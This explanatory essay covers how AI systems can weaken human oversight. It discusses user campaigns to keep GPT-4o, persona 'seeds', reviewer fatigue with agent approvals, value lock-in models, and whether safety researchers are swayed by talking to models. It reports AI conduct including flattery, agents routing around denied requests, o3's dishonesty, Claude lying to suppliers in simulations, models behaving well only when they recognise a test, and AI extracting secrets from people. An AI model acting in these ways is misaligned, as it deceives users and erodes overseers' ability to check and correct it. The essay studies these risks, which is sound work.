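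Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back. He wrote that some people's attachment to particular models seemed stronger than attachment to earlier technologies, and that suddenly removing models people relied on for their work had been a mistake. He also promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

In January 2026 OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, and OpenAI o4-mini in ChatGPT* that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did so despite renewed protests. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which is probably hundreds of thousands of people. It explained that it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It had since made warmth and enthusiasm adjustable in newer models.

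Safety researchers call a system "corrigible" if people can change it or shut it down without resistance. Users can also resist on a model's behalf, as GPT-4o's did when it was removed. Kirk and colleagues had anticipated this problem, citing people who grieved when companion services closed. TechWorld BD's *One in three use AI for emotional support* reports that users of AI companions described anxiety, disturbed sleep and other "symptoms of withdrawal" during outages. Anyone deciding whether to withdraw a model has to weigh such distress, which is real whether or not the model aimed to cause attachment. Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* adds that influence over people can contribute to other dangers, including loss of control.

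A sceptic could reply that customers often defend products they like. In 1985, Coca-Cola changed its recipe and brought the old one back within three months after a public outcry, without raising concerns about human control of the product. Some GPT-4o users also had practical complaints because the replacement handled their writing or routines differently, and listening to them made ordinary business sense.

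This reply is right about much of the episode. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product and had not declared it unsafe, so the reversal doesn't show that a company would restore a model it considered dangerous. The model's later retirement shows that attachment can delay a withdrawal without preventing it. But unlike a soft drink, GPT-4o had regular conversations with its users, and the warmth they wanted to keep was close to the quality that had worried OpenAI in April. If a company had to withdraw a model because it flattered or misled people, the users it had affected most might object most strongly. Their testimony would still matter, but would be poor evidence that the model was safe.

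### Personas that users help to spread

Some users may have helped a chatbot's character to spread. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, draws on hundreds of Reddit accounts whose owners believed they had awakened a personality in a chatbot. Most of these personalities appeared from April 2025 onwards, typically in GPT-4o. They shared many traits, including a fascination with spirals, so Lopez calls them "spiral personas".

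Their users published manifestos, campaigned for AI rights and posted "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez argues that the personas encouraged this and that many of the relationships were parasitic, meaning they helped the persona persist at the user's expense. Lopez also says that psychosis was the exception and that some relationships seemed harmless or even helpful. Users with an interest in mysticism, a history of mental illness or heavy use of psychedelics seemed particularly susceptible.

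The posts are real, but the similarities among them can be explained without a model that wants to spread. A chain letter gets people to pass it on even though it has no goals. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) reported that two copies of the model, left to talk to each other, often drifted into spiritual themes and talk of cosmic unity. Different users could therefore arrive at similar personas because the models share a tendency, and those users could then copy each other's language online.

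Lopez's reliance on Reddit also skews the sample. A persona that never led its user to post would not appear there, so a search will mostly find personas that spread. The essay cannot show how common such personas are, or whether the model or the user usually suggested posting. Complete transcripts would help with the second question by showing who first raised the idea. An experiment could give the same seeds to fresh models, with and without a willing user, and count how often the models output requests to be copied or preserved.

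If a persona's text leads people to campaign for its preservation, the campaign makes the model harder to withdraw, just as ordinary affection does. Overseers face this practical risk whether or not the model has a goal. Lopez's evidence makes it plausible that some GPT-4o users were led to campaign in this way, but it does not show how much they contributed to the model's return.

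## How influence weakens human review of AI

Attachment can make people resist a model's withdrawal, but most oversight is more routine, such as a developer approving a command, a doctor checking a scan or an official reading a summary. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides such work into monitoring a system and intervening when its behaviour creates a risk. Working with AI can weaken both.

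### Four steps to stopping a harmful action

To stop a harmful action, a reviewer has to look at it, notice the fault, believe their own judgement over the system's, and act. Suppose an AI agent attempts 10 harmful actions in a month. A fresh reviewer looks properly at 80% of them, notices the fault in 70% of those, and trusts that judgement enough to act 90% of the time:

10 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 5.04

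The reviewer stops about five of ten harmful actions. Some months later, the same person looks at 40% of them, notices the harm in 50% of those, and acts on 80% of what they notice, so they stop only 1.6. None of the three rates fell by more than half, but the number of harmful actions stopped fell by about two thirds. Restoring one rate recovers only part of the loss. Acting 90% of the time again would raise the total to 1.8, while looking at 80% again would raise it to 3.2.

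These numbers are invented. Real studies usually measure one step, or only the final result.

### Looking

When coding agents frequently ask for permission, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue".

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a special environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

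Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because more than 80% of testers approved the command even early on. They were not working on their own code, so a mistake would have done them little harm. Those who got through 50 prompts may also have been clicking faster from the start. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. Still, a reviewer who catches one clearly dangerous command in seven is a weak safeguard.

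Ordinary use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fits this pattern. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, which alone is weak evidence of careless review because most commands are safe. But they reject 39% of the agent's plans. Users must have rejected some of these because they changed their minds about the design, but they do seem to engage more with a plan than with a stream of small requests. Many stop looking at the requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

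A company could easily mistake repeated approval of an agent's actions for confidence in its product. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that such approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. However, some people who check fewer commands may have learned to follow the overall course of the work instead of each step. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

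### Noticing

Someone who reads a request carefully may still be unable to tell what is wrong with it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with AI agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. (A few cases involved both.)

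When people can't check work directly, they look for signs of quality. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers found code written by agents hard to review and sometimes took test results as a guarantee that it was correct. Wen and colleagues had already found that wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote. Mitchell and colleagues cite other research in which people took a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy.

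These shortcuts work better with human authors, since someone who writes clearly about a subject often knows it well. A language model writes fluently whether or not it is right, so fluency doesn't help a reviewer tell sound work from flawed work.

### Losing the skill to notice

Noticing a fault also takes skill, which people may lose if they only supervise. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. But skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching may have become a beginner again. The operator then has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

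The operator also needs to know what the process is doing when taking over. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who takes over suddenly can't prepare this way. Watching is hard too, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens.

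Bainbridge saw a more serious irony in installing a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asking the operator to check those decisions. The operator can judge only whether they look broadly acceptable, and Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The first people to supervise an automated plant could draw on what they had learned by running it themselves, but their successors would lack that experience. Today's senior programmers are like those first supervisors, since they learned to write code before agents could do it for them.

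Medicine offers more direct evidence of lost skill, but the findings conflict. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to help find growths during colonoscopies. The study compared colonoscopies done without the AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before and 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the fall.

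*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss. The study followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before they had the AI and 27.2% after they lost it. Inexperienced doctors did better while they had the AI, but after they lost it their results were not clearly better or worse than before they had it.

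The two results may be compatible. The AI had not measurably helped the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The estimate for that group is also imprecise, and is consistent with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. Deskilling is therefore plausible for reviewers of AI but far from established, and it may depend on how much of the work they hand over to AI.

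### Trusting one's own judgement

A reviewer who suspects a fault in an AI system must still decide whether to trust that suspicion or the system. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied an extreme form of automation bias that they call "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. In three experiments, 1,372 people answered questions adapted from a test in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

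Some participants could consult a chatbot, and they did so on more than half of the questions. Hidden instructions made it right on some questions and wrong on others. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot outscored people without it by 25 percentage points when it was right, and scored 15 points lower when it was wrong. Across the three experiments, people with the chatbot accepted its faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to figures quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

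Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after errors, so their confidence was a poor guide to when they should check its answers. Paying them for each correct answer and giving them feedback improved their scores but did not remove the effect. People deferred to the chatbot more often if they trusted AI more, scored lower on reasoning ability, or enjoyed effortful thinking less.

Such reliance can still be sensible. If the gain of 25 points and the loss of 15 held at any error rate, the chatbot would raise average scores as long as it was right on more than about 38% of questions. But a reviewer's job is to catch the system's errors, and reliance does harm when the system is wrong, so a habit that improves someone's work can also make them worse at checking the AI.

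Mitchell and colleagues point out that people agree with an AI more readily when they see its decision before making their own.

### Acting

Even a confident reviewer may let a fault pass, because the user who reviews an agent's work also wants the task finished. In the data-labelling experiment described earlier, people corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when corrections took extra effort. Bainbridge observed that skilled operators know they can take over if necessary. People who have lost the skill to do the work may hesitate to stop the system that does it.

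Human review also depends on refusals having an effect. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents look for another way to complete a task when a user denies a request. This helps if the user objected only to one step, but not if they objected to that step's purpose. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

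### Could weak reviews train the next model?

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that weak reviews could also affect future models. If developers train the next model on approvals from tired reviewers, it may learn to produce more of what those reviewers approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These outputs then make careful review less likely, and the feedback gets worse again.

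Researchers have tested parts of this loop but not the whole of it.

| Link in the loop | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Reviewers catch less as a session goes on | Anthropic measured a fall in one test |
| Long use of AI reduces reviewers' skill | Two colonoscopy studies disagree |
| Training on fallible approval makes errors harder to catch | Wen and colleagues measured this in small models |
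| Approvals from tired users of agents shape the next model | Conjecture |
| Each new model weakens its reviewers further | Conjecture |

The loop also requires human approval to be a large part of training. Developers increasingly use AI graders and automatic checks, so tired users distort training less. Mitchell and colleagues see this shift as a further problem because it also makes human feedback less able to correct the system. They propose checking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its users show signs of fatigue, which would be a good test of the fourth link.

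### When an assistant holds its user in place

A different feedback loop could form between a person and an assistant that learns their values. For example, a safety reviewer's assistant might have learned last year how much risk she accepts. If new evidence now justifies a stricter standard, the assistant may still draft her assessments to the old one. Because the drafts sound like her, she may trust them and use the assistant more, which gives it more chances to keep her applying the old standard.

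Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of this "value lock-in" at Google DeepMind. In its simplest version, two things change at each step:

change in user's values = α × (assistant's picture of them − user's values) + w × (values that suit current conditions − user's values)

change in assistant's picture = λ × (user's values − assistant's picture)

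Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, w is how quickly the user learns from the world, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of the user. If conditions change at a steady speed v, the user ends up behind them by

v × (α + λ) ÷ (λ × w)

In the standard settings, v is 0.002, λ is 0.1 and w is 0.05. The user then lags behind the world by 0.04 with no pull from the assistant, by 0.08 when α is 0.1, and by 0.24 when α is 0.5. But the gap between the user and the assistant stays at v ÷ λ, or 0.02, at any strength of pull. A user who judges the assistant by how well it fits them therefore sees the same small gap while both fall further behind the world. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap".

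Agreeable answers make the trap harder to escape. In the model, the chance that someone uses the assistant is

e^(−γ × (1 − s) × d²)

where d is the gap between the user's values and the assistant's picture of them, γ is how sensitive the user is to that gap, and s is the assistant's sycophancy. Take a gap of 0.5 and the standard γ of 5. With no sycophancy, the user turns to the assistant 29% of the time. With s at 0.8, the figure is 78%. The assistant has learned nothing new about what the user now wants, but its agreeable manner hides that.

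The model contains no data from people. Tomašev and colleagues argue that more use brings more influence, but in their simulations the strength of the pull stays fixed however much people use the assistant. They also assume that conditions move in the right direction. They acknowledge that if a society were drifting towards weaker human rights, an assistant that held people to their earlier values might protect those rights.

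In the model, an assistant that updates faster does less harm. With α at 0.5, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the user's lag from 0.24 to 0.08. A real assistant would have to learn that the reviewer's standard had changed, which is difficult if she reads its drafts while she is still deciding what she thinks.

### Officials who rely on the same system

Public control of AI depends on people who rarely inspect AI systems themselves. A lawmaker considering an AI bill might ask an AI assistant to summarise it, compare the evidence and draft questions for a hearing. The assistant would then be advising on rules for systems like itself, and its developer may have a stake in the outcome. The experiments in this section involved volunteers, programmers and doctors, so applying their results to lawmakers is an inference.

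Politicians have always relied on staff, experts and lobbyists to understand technical subjects. These advisers make different mistakes and have reasons to point out each other's. Suppose five advisers read a bill and each has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it about one time in 3,000. If they all read the same AI summary instead, and it leaves out the flaw 20% of the time, all five will miss it one time in five. Real advisers are never fully independent, so the difference would be smaller in practice, but it could still be large.

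The same applies to estimates. If one official puts a risk 10 points too high and another puts it 10 points too low, their average is right. If both use an assistant's estimate that is 10 points too low, their average is also 10 points too low, and adding more officials who use that estimate won't help. Under the diversity prediction theorem, which Tomašev and colleagues refer to, the squared error of a group's average estimate equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates.

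Checks that should be independent can also fail together if they rely on the same AI. Gaube and colleagues recommend at least three layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct a single AI report, a system designer might watch for declining accuracy across many reports, and a compliance officer might order the hospital to retrain the system. If all three relied on summaries from one model, they could all miss a fault that the summaries left out.

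Tomašev and colleagues also describe a slower effect, in an extension of their model where the norms people adapt to partly follow the population's own values. If institutions respond as quickly as individuals learn, these norms move at half the speed of the outside change when assistants have no pull, and at one-third its speed when α equals λ. A legislature that waits for public opinion would then be delayed, because assistants slow the change in people's values.

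Officials may still have good reason to use AI. A lawmaker with a small staff might otherwise hear mainly from lobbyists, and a good AI summary could include what the lobbyists left out. Using a second model would help to the extent that the two models made different errors. It would be safer still for someone to read the bill and the main evidence without AI before seeing any summary.

### Remedies for each step

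Reviewers can guard against misplaced trust in an AI by recording their own judgement before they see the system's. Any disagreement is then visible to both the reviewer and a later auditor. Mitchell and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures that forced people to think for themselves reduced overreliance, although users tended to like such systems less. The protection may weaken over time. In Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people always answered before they saw the biased model's answer, but their first answers still became more biased.

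To counter fatigue, Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shifts, and rotation between tasks or between work with and without AI. They also suggest pauses at important moments, during which the reviewer has to answer a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" They draw these ideas from research on attention and from fields such as aviation, and do not test them on people who supervise agents.

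Bainbridge observed that plants often made operators write a log to keep them alert, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reviewers could answer routine questions in the same way, which is a reason to doubt safeguards that rely on such questions.

Regular practice can help reviewers keep their skills. Bainbridge suggested that operators of automated plants take manual control for a short period in each shift, or train on a simulator if that was impractical. Reviewers of code or medical scans could likewise do some of their work without AI. Making reviewers less reluctant to act requires changing the job. Mitchell and colleagues would separate reviewers from anyone who benefits when the AI's output is approved, and drop targets that reward speed.

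Organisations can also measure whether review is working by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch, as airports do with baggage screeners. This is more informative than the approval rate, which can rise because reviewers have stopped reading. Tracking how long each review takes is less reliable, because reviewers who know about it can wait before clicking. It also puts them under surveillance.

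All these measures take time, and people under pressure may ignore them or switch them off. Some users in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* accepted the risk of automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses modelling to argue that sending more decisions to a reviewer who is getting tired can make the outcome less safe. Mitchell and colleagues agree that expert attention is scarce and would reserve it for actions that need human judgement.

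The four-step model shows how much this can matter. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests, 10 of them harmful, and the reviewer can look properly at only 20. If all 200 need the reviewer's approval and the 20 are chosen at random, they will include one harmful request on average. At the fresh reviewer's rates for noticing and acting, the reviewer then stops an average of 0.6 of the 10 harmful requests. If an automatic filter instead picks 20 requests that include 8 of the harmful ones, the reviewer stops about five.

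The other two harmful requests never reach a person, so somebody has to check what the filter lets through. The filter may also miss the same problems as the agent if both use the same model. The reviewer still has to read all 20 requests properly, and the organisation can test this by planting an error among them.

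## Safety researchers whose views changed through talking to models

Safety researchers judge how dangerous the models themselves are, whereas an ordinary reviewer judges one piece of work at a time. The researchers' views can affect how developers train the next models, so if talking to models changed those views for bad reasons, the damage could spread well beyond the researchers' own conversations.

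David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, has described in unusual detail how talking to models changed his views. Until 2026 he led Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), a podcast interview, he compares unsafe AI to uranium. The programme planned to keep a powerful system in secure containment and release only products, such as software, that come with a mathematical proof that they meet a specification. Dalrymple put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 70% in 2022 and at about 5% by July 2026.

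The programme itself changed direction in late 2025, but ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes the change to the speed of AI progress. Dalrymple has since become the programme's technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

### The case for a natural concept of goodness

Dalrymple's central claim is that the leading models learned what goodness is sometime between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. *Dialogue* (davidad and Alfour, 2026) is his written debate with Gabriel Alfour, who runs projects aimed at slowing AI progress. In it, Dalrymple calls goodness a "natural abstraction", a concept that very different minds would arrive at independently because it fits the way things are. He compares it to integration in mathematics, which has a simple core idea and many techniques that aliens would mostly share.

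As a child, Dalrymple expected very intelligent machines to be wise as well. He changed his mind after AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without any human games and still beat the version that had learned from them, which suggested that strategic skill could develop without human values. Language models, however, start by learning from human writing. He now thinks that their most efficient way to gain strategic skill involves learning nearly all human concepts, including goodness, and making those concepts more coherent.

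He also cites experiments on "emergent misalignment", in which models trained to write insecure code also praised Hitler. He argues that if teaching a model one bad habit leads to others, training it in one virtue should strengthen the rest. He blames the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 on too much training against automatic checks, and thinks that models did better when an AI graded their answers against written principles. The experiments suggest that models represent a general difference between good and bad behaviour, but they don't show that this representation is accurate or that it would still guide a far more capable system.

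In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (Vals and davidad, 2026), Dalrymple distinguishes learning the concept of goodness from acting on it by default, and both from acting on it under pressure. He accepts that current models often deceive users, but expects models that reflect on themselves and improve their own training to move towards goodness. He therefore favours letting AI capabilities keep growing, and would have laboratories replace quick human ratings and most automatic checks with models that grade their own answers. If he is wrong, following this advice would remove checks that might have revealed the mistake.

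His 5% consists of five risks of about one point each. One is that he is wrong about models tending towards wisdom. The others are competition between solar farms and food crops for land, misuse of biology, a military first strike, and a war between two powerful coalitions. If being wrong about wisdom led to catastrophe half the time, one point would imply only a 2% chance that he is wrong. Someone who kept that assumption and his other figures but put the chance at 30% would get a total risk of 19%.

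The figure also depends on what Dalrymple counts as a catastrophe. He thinks gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human control over society, is inevitable and not necessarily bad. Someone who shared all his predictions but counted that loss as a catastrophe would give a far higher figure.

### What the conversations contributed

Dalrymple says that his confidence in a natural concept of goodness returned "as a result of talking to LLMs about it". Since GPT-2, he had questioned new models to see whether they were becoming wise. He thought they were not until 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 seemed to be heading in the right direction. With Gemini, he felt he was making progress on philosophical questions he had put aside years earlier at Oxford. Either a wise model or one merely fluent in his way of thinking could produce that feeling. Shaw and Nave found that a chatbot made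 people more confident even when they got answers wrong.

He thinks that existing benchmarks capture goodness poorly, and that question-and-answer tests don't capture it at all. But he believes that people with more than 1,000 hours of experience, himself included, can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours.

He acknowledges the risk to his own judgement. He says he would have stayed away from language models if he had cared only about his "epistemic integrity", but that he is unusually well suited to understanding them and thought the trade-off worthwhile for humanity. In the interview, he says of his experiences with models, "I can't even transfer the evidence", and tells listeners not to change their views just because he is convinced.

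Such convictions can still spread to other researchers. According to Dalrymple, the safety researcher Andrew Critch also put the risk between 70% and 80% in 2022 and now puts it below 50%, partly because of conversations with Dalrymple. Good arguments may have persuaded Critch in the ordinary way. But if those arguments rest on experiences that he cannot check, his lower estimate adds little independent support for Dalrymple's view.

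Alfour's main objection is that people "fine-tune" their brains on whatever they spend time with. Someone who repeatedly sees one thing follow another comes to expect that pattern, whatever they officially believe. They also develop tastes and start to imagine how their usual companion would react to an idea. Alfour thinks this happens to everyone, however clever or detached. Dalrymple agrees that it is part of engaging with models, and says he deliberately increased the effect to get more information out of them.

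They disagree more about whether evidence would correct a mistake. Dalrymple says he adjusts quickly when his beliefs conflict with what he observes. Alfour replies that sharp evidence is rare and that people can usually save a theory by adding an exception. They may have stopped considering rival theories by the time one looks better.

One of Dalrymple's explanations shows the difficulty. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, points out that Claude plays ruthlessly in business simulations run by the company Andon Labs, using tactics such as lying to suppliers. Dalrymple suspects the cause is a training technique in which Anthropic tells the model that it is in an evaluation and should try to break the evaluation. He thinks Claude may have learned from this that simulations don't count. This could be right, though he says he can't prove it. It is also the kind of exception Alfour has in mind. Researchers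 could test the explanation by training two copies of a model, one with the technique and one without, and comparing how they play.

### Was an expert misled, or is alignment easy?

Ivan Vendrov, who regards Dalrymple as one of the people who best understand the risks of AI, saw two possibilities. If Dalrymple is wrong, models have convinced an expert that they can safely improve themselves, which Dalrymple used to think was extremely hard to achieve, and Vendrov would consider that a very bad sign. If Dalrymple is right, the technical problem of alignment is largely solved, and what remains is to scale up the good models and help them work together.

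Several replies rejected the choice. One suggested that people grow fond of what they study for a long time, and that this fondness distorts their judgement without anyone manipulating them. Economists tend to play down the horrors of capitalism, and military history enthusiasts tend to play down the horrors of war, though both groups usually know far more about their subject than outsiders do. Another reply proposed that the conversations are some evidence that models will stay aligned, but that Dalrymple is overconfident and gives them too much weight.

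Vendrov's first option therefore combines two separate claims, that Dalrymple is wrong and that the models misled him. Showing that fondness influenced Dalrymple would not show that he is wrong, because people can reach true conclusions by unreliable means. Vendrov's second option also goes too far. Dalrymple could be right that today's models are a better starting point than anyone expected, even if much of the work remains. In January 2026 Dalrymple still called a risk of 5–8% "unacceptable". A model might understand goodness without caring about it, or be replaced by a different kind of system that doesn't share its character.

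Fondness is a plausible third option, but the model's influence can be part of it. Developers train models partly on people's approval, and people tend to approve more of a model they like. In Kirk's month-long trial, people who talked with warmer versions of a model became more inclined to think AI systems are conscious. A researcher's affection could likewise be an unintended effect of training, and it would make the researcher a weaker check on the model even if nothing in the model was directed at that result.

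Dalrymple judged Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 to be steps in the wrong direction and thought that Fable 5 put Anthropic back on track, which is evidence that he was not simply charmed by every new model. However, he may have been judging how rewarding the conversations were. He describes an experiment in which Cameron Berg asked models whether there is anything it is like to be them and then told them not to hedge. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 switched to yes, while 4.7 and 4.8 stayed uncertain. Staying uncertain under pressure could make a model less engaging to talk to, but also more honest.

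### Why more conversation may not settle it

Talking to a model can expose lies, crude reasoning and cruelty, but it is a much less reliable way to tell a good model from one that has only learned to sound good.

Suppose that a model is equally likely to be good, merely convincing or clumsy. Good and convincing models each sound wise in 90% of conversations, and clumsy models in 10%. After one wise-sounding conversation, a researcher should raise the chance that the model is good from 33% to 47%, and the chance that it is merely convincing by the same amount. A hundred more such conversations would all but rule out a clumsy model, but the chance that the model is good could never pass 50%, because good and convincing models sound wise equally often.

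Labenz had Fable 5 write the interview's introduction, in which Fable agrees with Dalrymple on a point of ethics. Fable then adds that his theory predicts this agreement no better than a rival theory, in which the model reflects what wise-sounding people approve of. The introduction calls this a "double-prediction problem". Both theories would also predict the admission, so it doesn't help decide between them either.

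The way Dalrymple questions models may add to the problem. He recommends about a dozen turns of patient curiosity, followed by the user's deepest questions, and suggests telling the model that he, davidad, thinks it is good at philosophy. This gives the model many clues about what the user hopes to find, and research on sycophancy suggests that some models will respond accordingly. Dalrymple uses this method because models become guarded when a conversation looks like a hostile test, so an interrogation may show little of how they usually behave, but a friendly conversation can also distort the result.

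Dalrymple also advises people to insist on honesty and learn to detect and object to ever subtler deceptions. Alfour calls this advice harmful. Someone who objects to each lie until they find no more may have reached the limit of what they can detect. Better evidence of honesty would be a model that stops lying altogether after a few objections, without moving to subtler lies. Dalrymple answers that he still finds subtle deceptions every day and has never claimed that they disappear. He attributes them to flawed training and thinks he can perceive a more truthful tendency underneath, though nobody else can easily check this.

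### Tests that could separate the explanations

A prediction is harder to adjust afterwards if it was written down in advance. Dalrymple predicts that much of the confusion about morality and its classic dilemmas will have dissolved by 2032. Alfour's list of what would count as progress includes reliable solutions to coordination problems and to enduring disputes such as abortion and euthanasia, but he requires that these solutions not become common knowledge through mass influence by language models. That condition is essential because if most people consulted the same few models, they might come to agree whether or not the models were right.

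Testing predictions about models would give an answer sooner, and Dalrymple's claim about two hours of conversation is easy to test. He could talk to six new models, rank them by how often they will deceive people in tests nobody has run yet, and seal the ranking. A random ranking would have a 1 in 720 chance of being perfect. Success would show that his impressions contain information about how models behave, but not that any of the models is trustworthy enough to be given more power.

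A second group could make the same predictions without talking to the models, using only records of what the models did. The records would need to leave out the models' names and explanations, which might persuade this group. If the people who talked to the models predicted better, they would have learned something from conversation that was missing from the records. If they viewed the models more favourably but predicted no better, that would suggest the models had influenced them. Alfour accepts impressions as evidence when they come from putting models in many realistic moral situations and classifying how the models acted. Dalrymple would also like randomized trials that place different AI agents in realistic settings, and better tools for inspecting models from the inside.

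These tests share a weakness. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them would impress both groups.

### Researchers who avoid talking to models

In late 2024 Dalrymple discouraged people from investigating models as he does. By July 2026 he was encouraging podcast listeners to try it. But in the January 2026 debate with Alfour, he said it would be best if some people refused to engage with models at all. He described this as a hedge against "memetic compromise", the risk that ideas picked up from models might corrupt people's judgement. He would also like some people who haven't been influenced by models to help approve any account of goodness that models help produce. Vendrov similarly proposes a reserve of safety researchers who don't talk to models.

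Such a group could notice a shift in opinion that everyone else had come to see as normal. But it would be hard to keep separate, because its members would still read colleagues' work, which might contain model outputs or ideas that came from them. One person who replied to Vendrov decided to stop reading anything by a prominent researcher who talks to models extensively, and thought a sizeable share of the field should do the same. Avoiding such researchers' work would cut the group off from some of the people who know most about how models behave.

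People who volunteer to avoid AI would make a poor comparison group because they probably distrust it already. If they stayed worried while heavy users became optimistic, the difference might have existed from the start. A fairer way to measure how much contact with models changes opinions would be to randomly assign willing new researchers to spend several months with or without models, and record their estimates of the risk before and after. Testing whether their new opinions were more accurate would also require them to make predictions that others could check.

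### Staff who use internal models all day

Some replies to Vendrov raised a larger worry about people who work at AI companies. Staff may use faster, more capable models than the public does, before all the safeguards are in place. Their colleagues use the same models, so a distorted idea could reach someone from both the model and a person they trust, and seem to have independent support. The person who made this argument in most detail doubted that current models are capable enough to do much of this yet.

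Public statements from Anthropic staff show that heavy exposure to models doesn't make everyone complacent. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that staff there "really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone, Fortune (2026) reported. According to another Fortune (2026) article, he puts the chance of this happening within a decade at more than 10%, at least twice Dalrymple's figure for catastrophe of any kind.

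A few outspoken people can't show how talking to models affects the average employee's views, and nobody knows what those few would believe if they had used models less. Staff can also fear AI in general while trusting their own company's model too much. Optimism among staff would be just as hard to interpret, since hope may have led them to join and many have a financial interest in the company's success. A company could learn more by giving teams access to a new internal model in random order and asking everyone, before and during the rollout, how likely that model is to deceive its users.

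## How AI influence is measured

Researchers measure three aspects of AI influence: capability (whether a model can change people's minds when instructed to), propensity (whether it tries to without being instructed), and effect (whether anyone's mind actually changed). None of these measures can substitute for the others. For example, a model that could talk voters out of supporting a policy may never try to, and a model's flattery may still lead someone to a false belief when the model has no aim of persuading them.

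The right measurement depends on the concern. A government worried about propagandists needs to know how capable a model is of persuading people, because propagandists will instruct it to persuade. A company deciding whether to trust a model's account of its own work needs to know the model's propensity to mislead without being told to. Anyone asking whether AI has already influenced the public needs evidence of its effect on people.

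### Can the model influence people?

Persuasion experiments like those described earlier measure capability, because the researchers tell the model what to argue for. The UK's AI Security Institute has run many such experiments. Its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports dozens of studies with over 80,000 participants. A year earlier, Gausen, who works there, gave a figure of nearly 100,000, so the two totals must count different things. The institute divides influence into persuasion, deception and "relationship-seeking", in which a model encourages the user to treat it as a social partner. Its programme includes the persuasion experiments with 77,000 people and Kirk's month-long trial of warm and cold models.

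To study deception, the team had about 16,000 people play conversation games. Players held secret information and had an incentive not to share it if their partner was an AI. Gausen reports that AI systems were better than humans at getting players to reveal it. To succeed, a model presumably had to pass as human and ask good questions, so the result may reflect both skills. Players knew their partner might be an AI, which should have made them harder to fool than an office worker answering a routine message.

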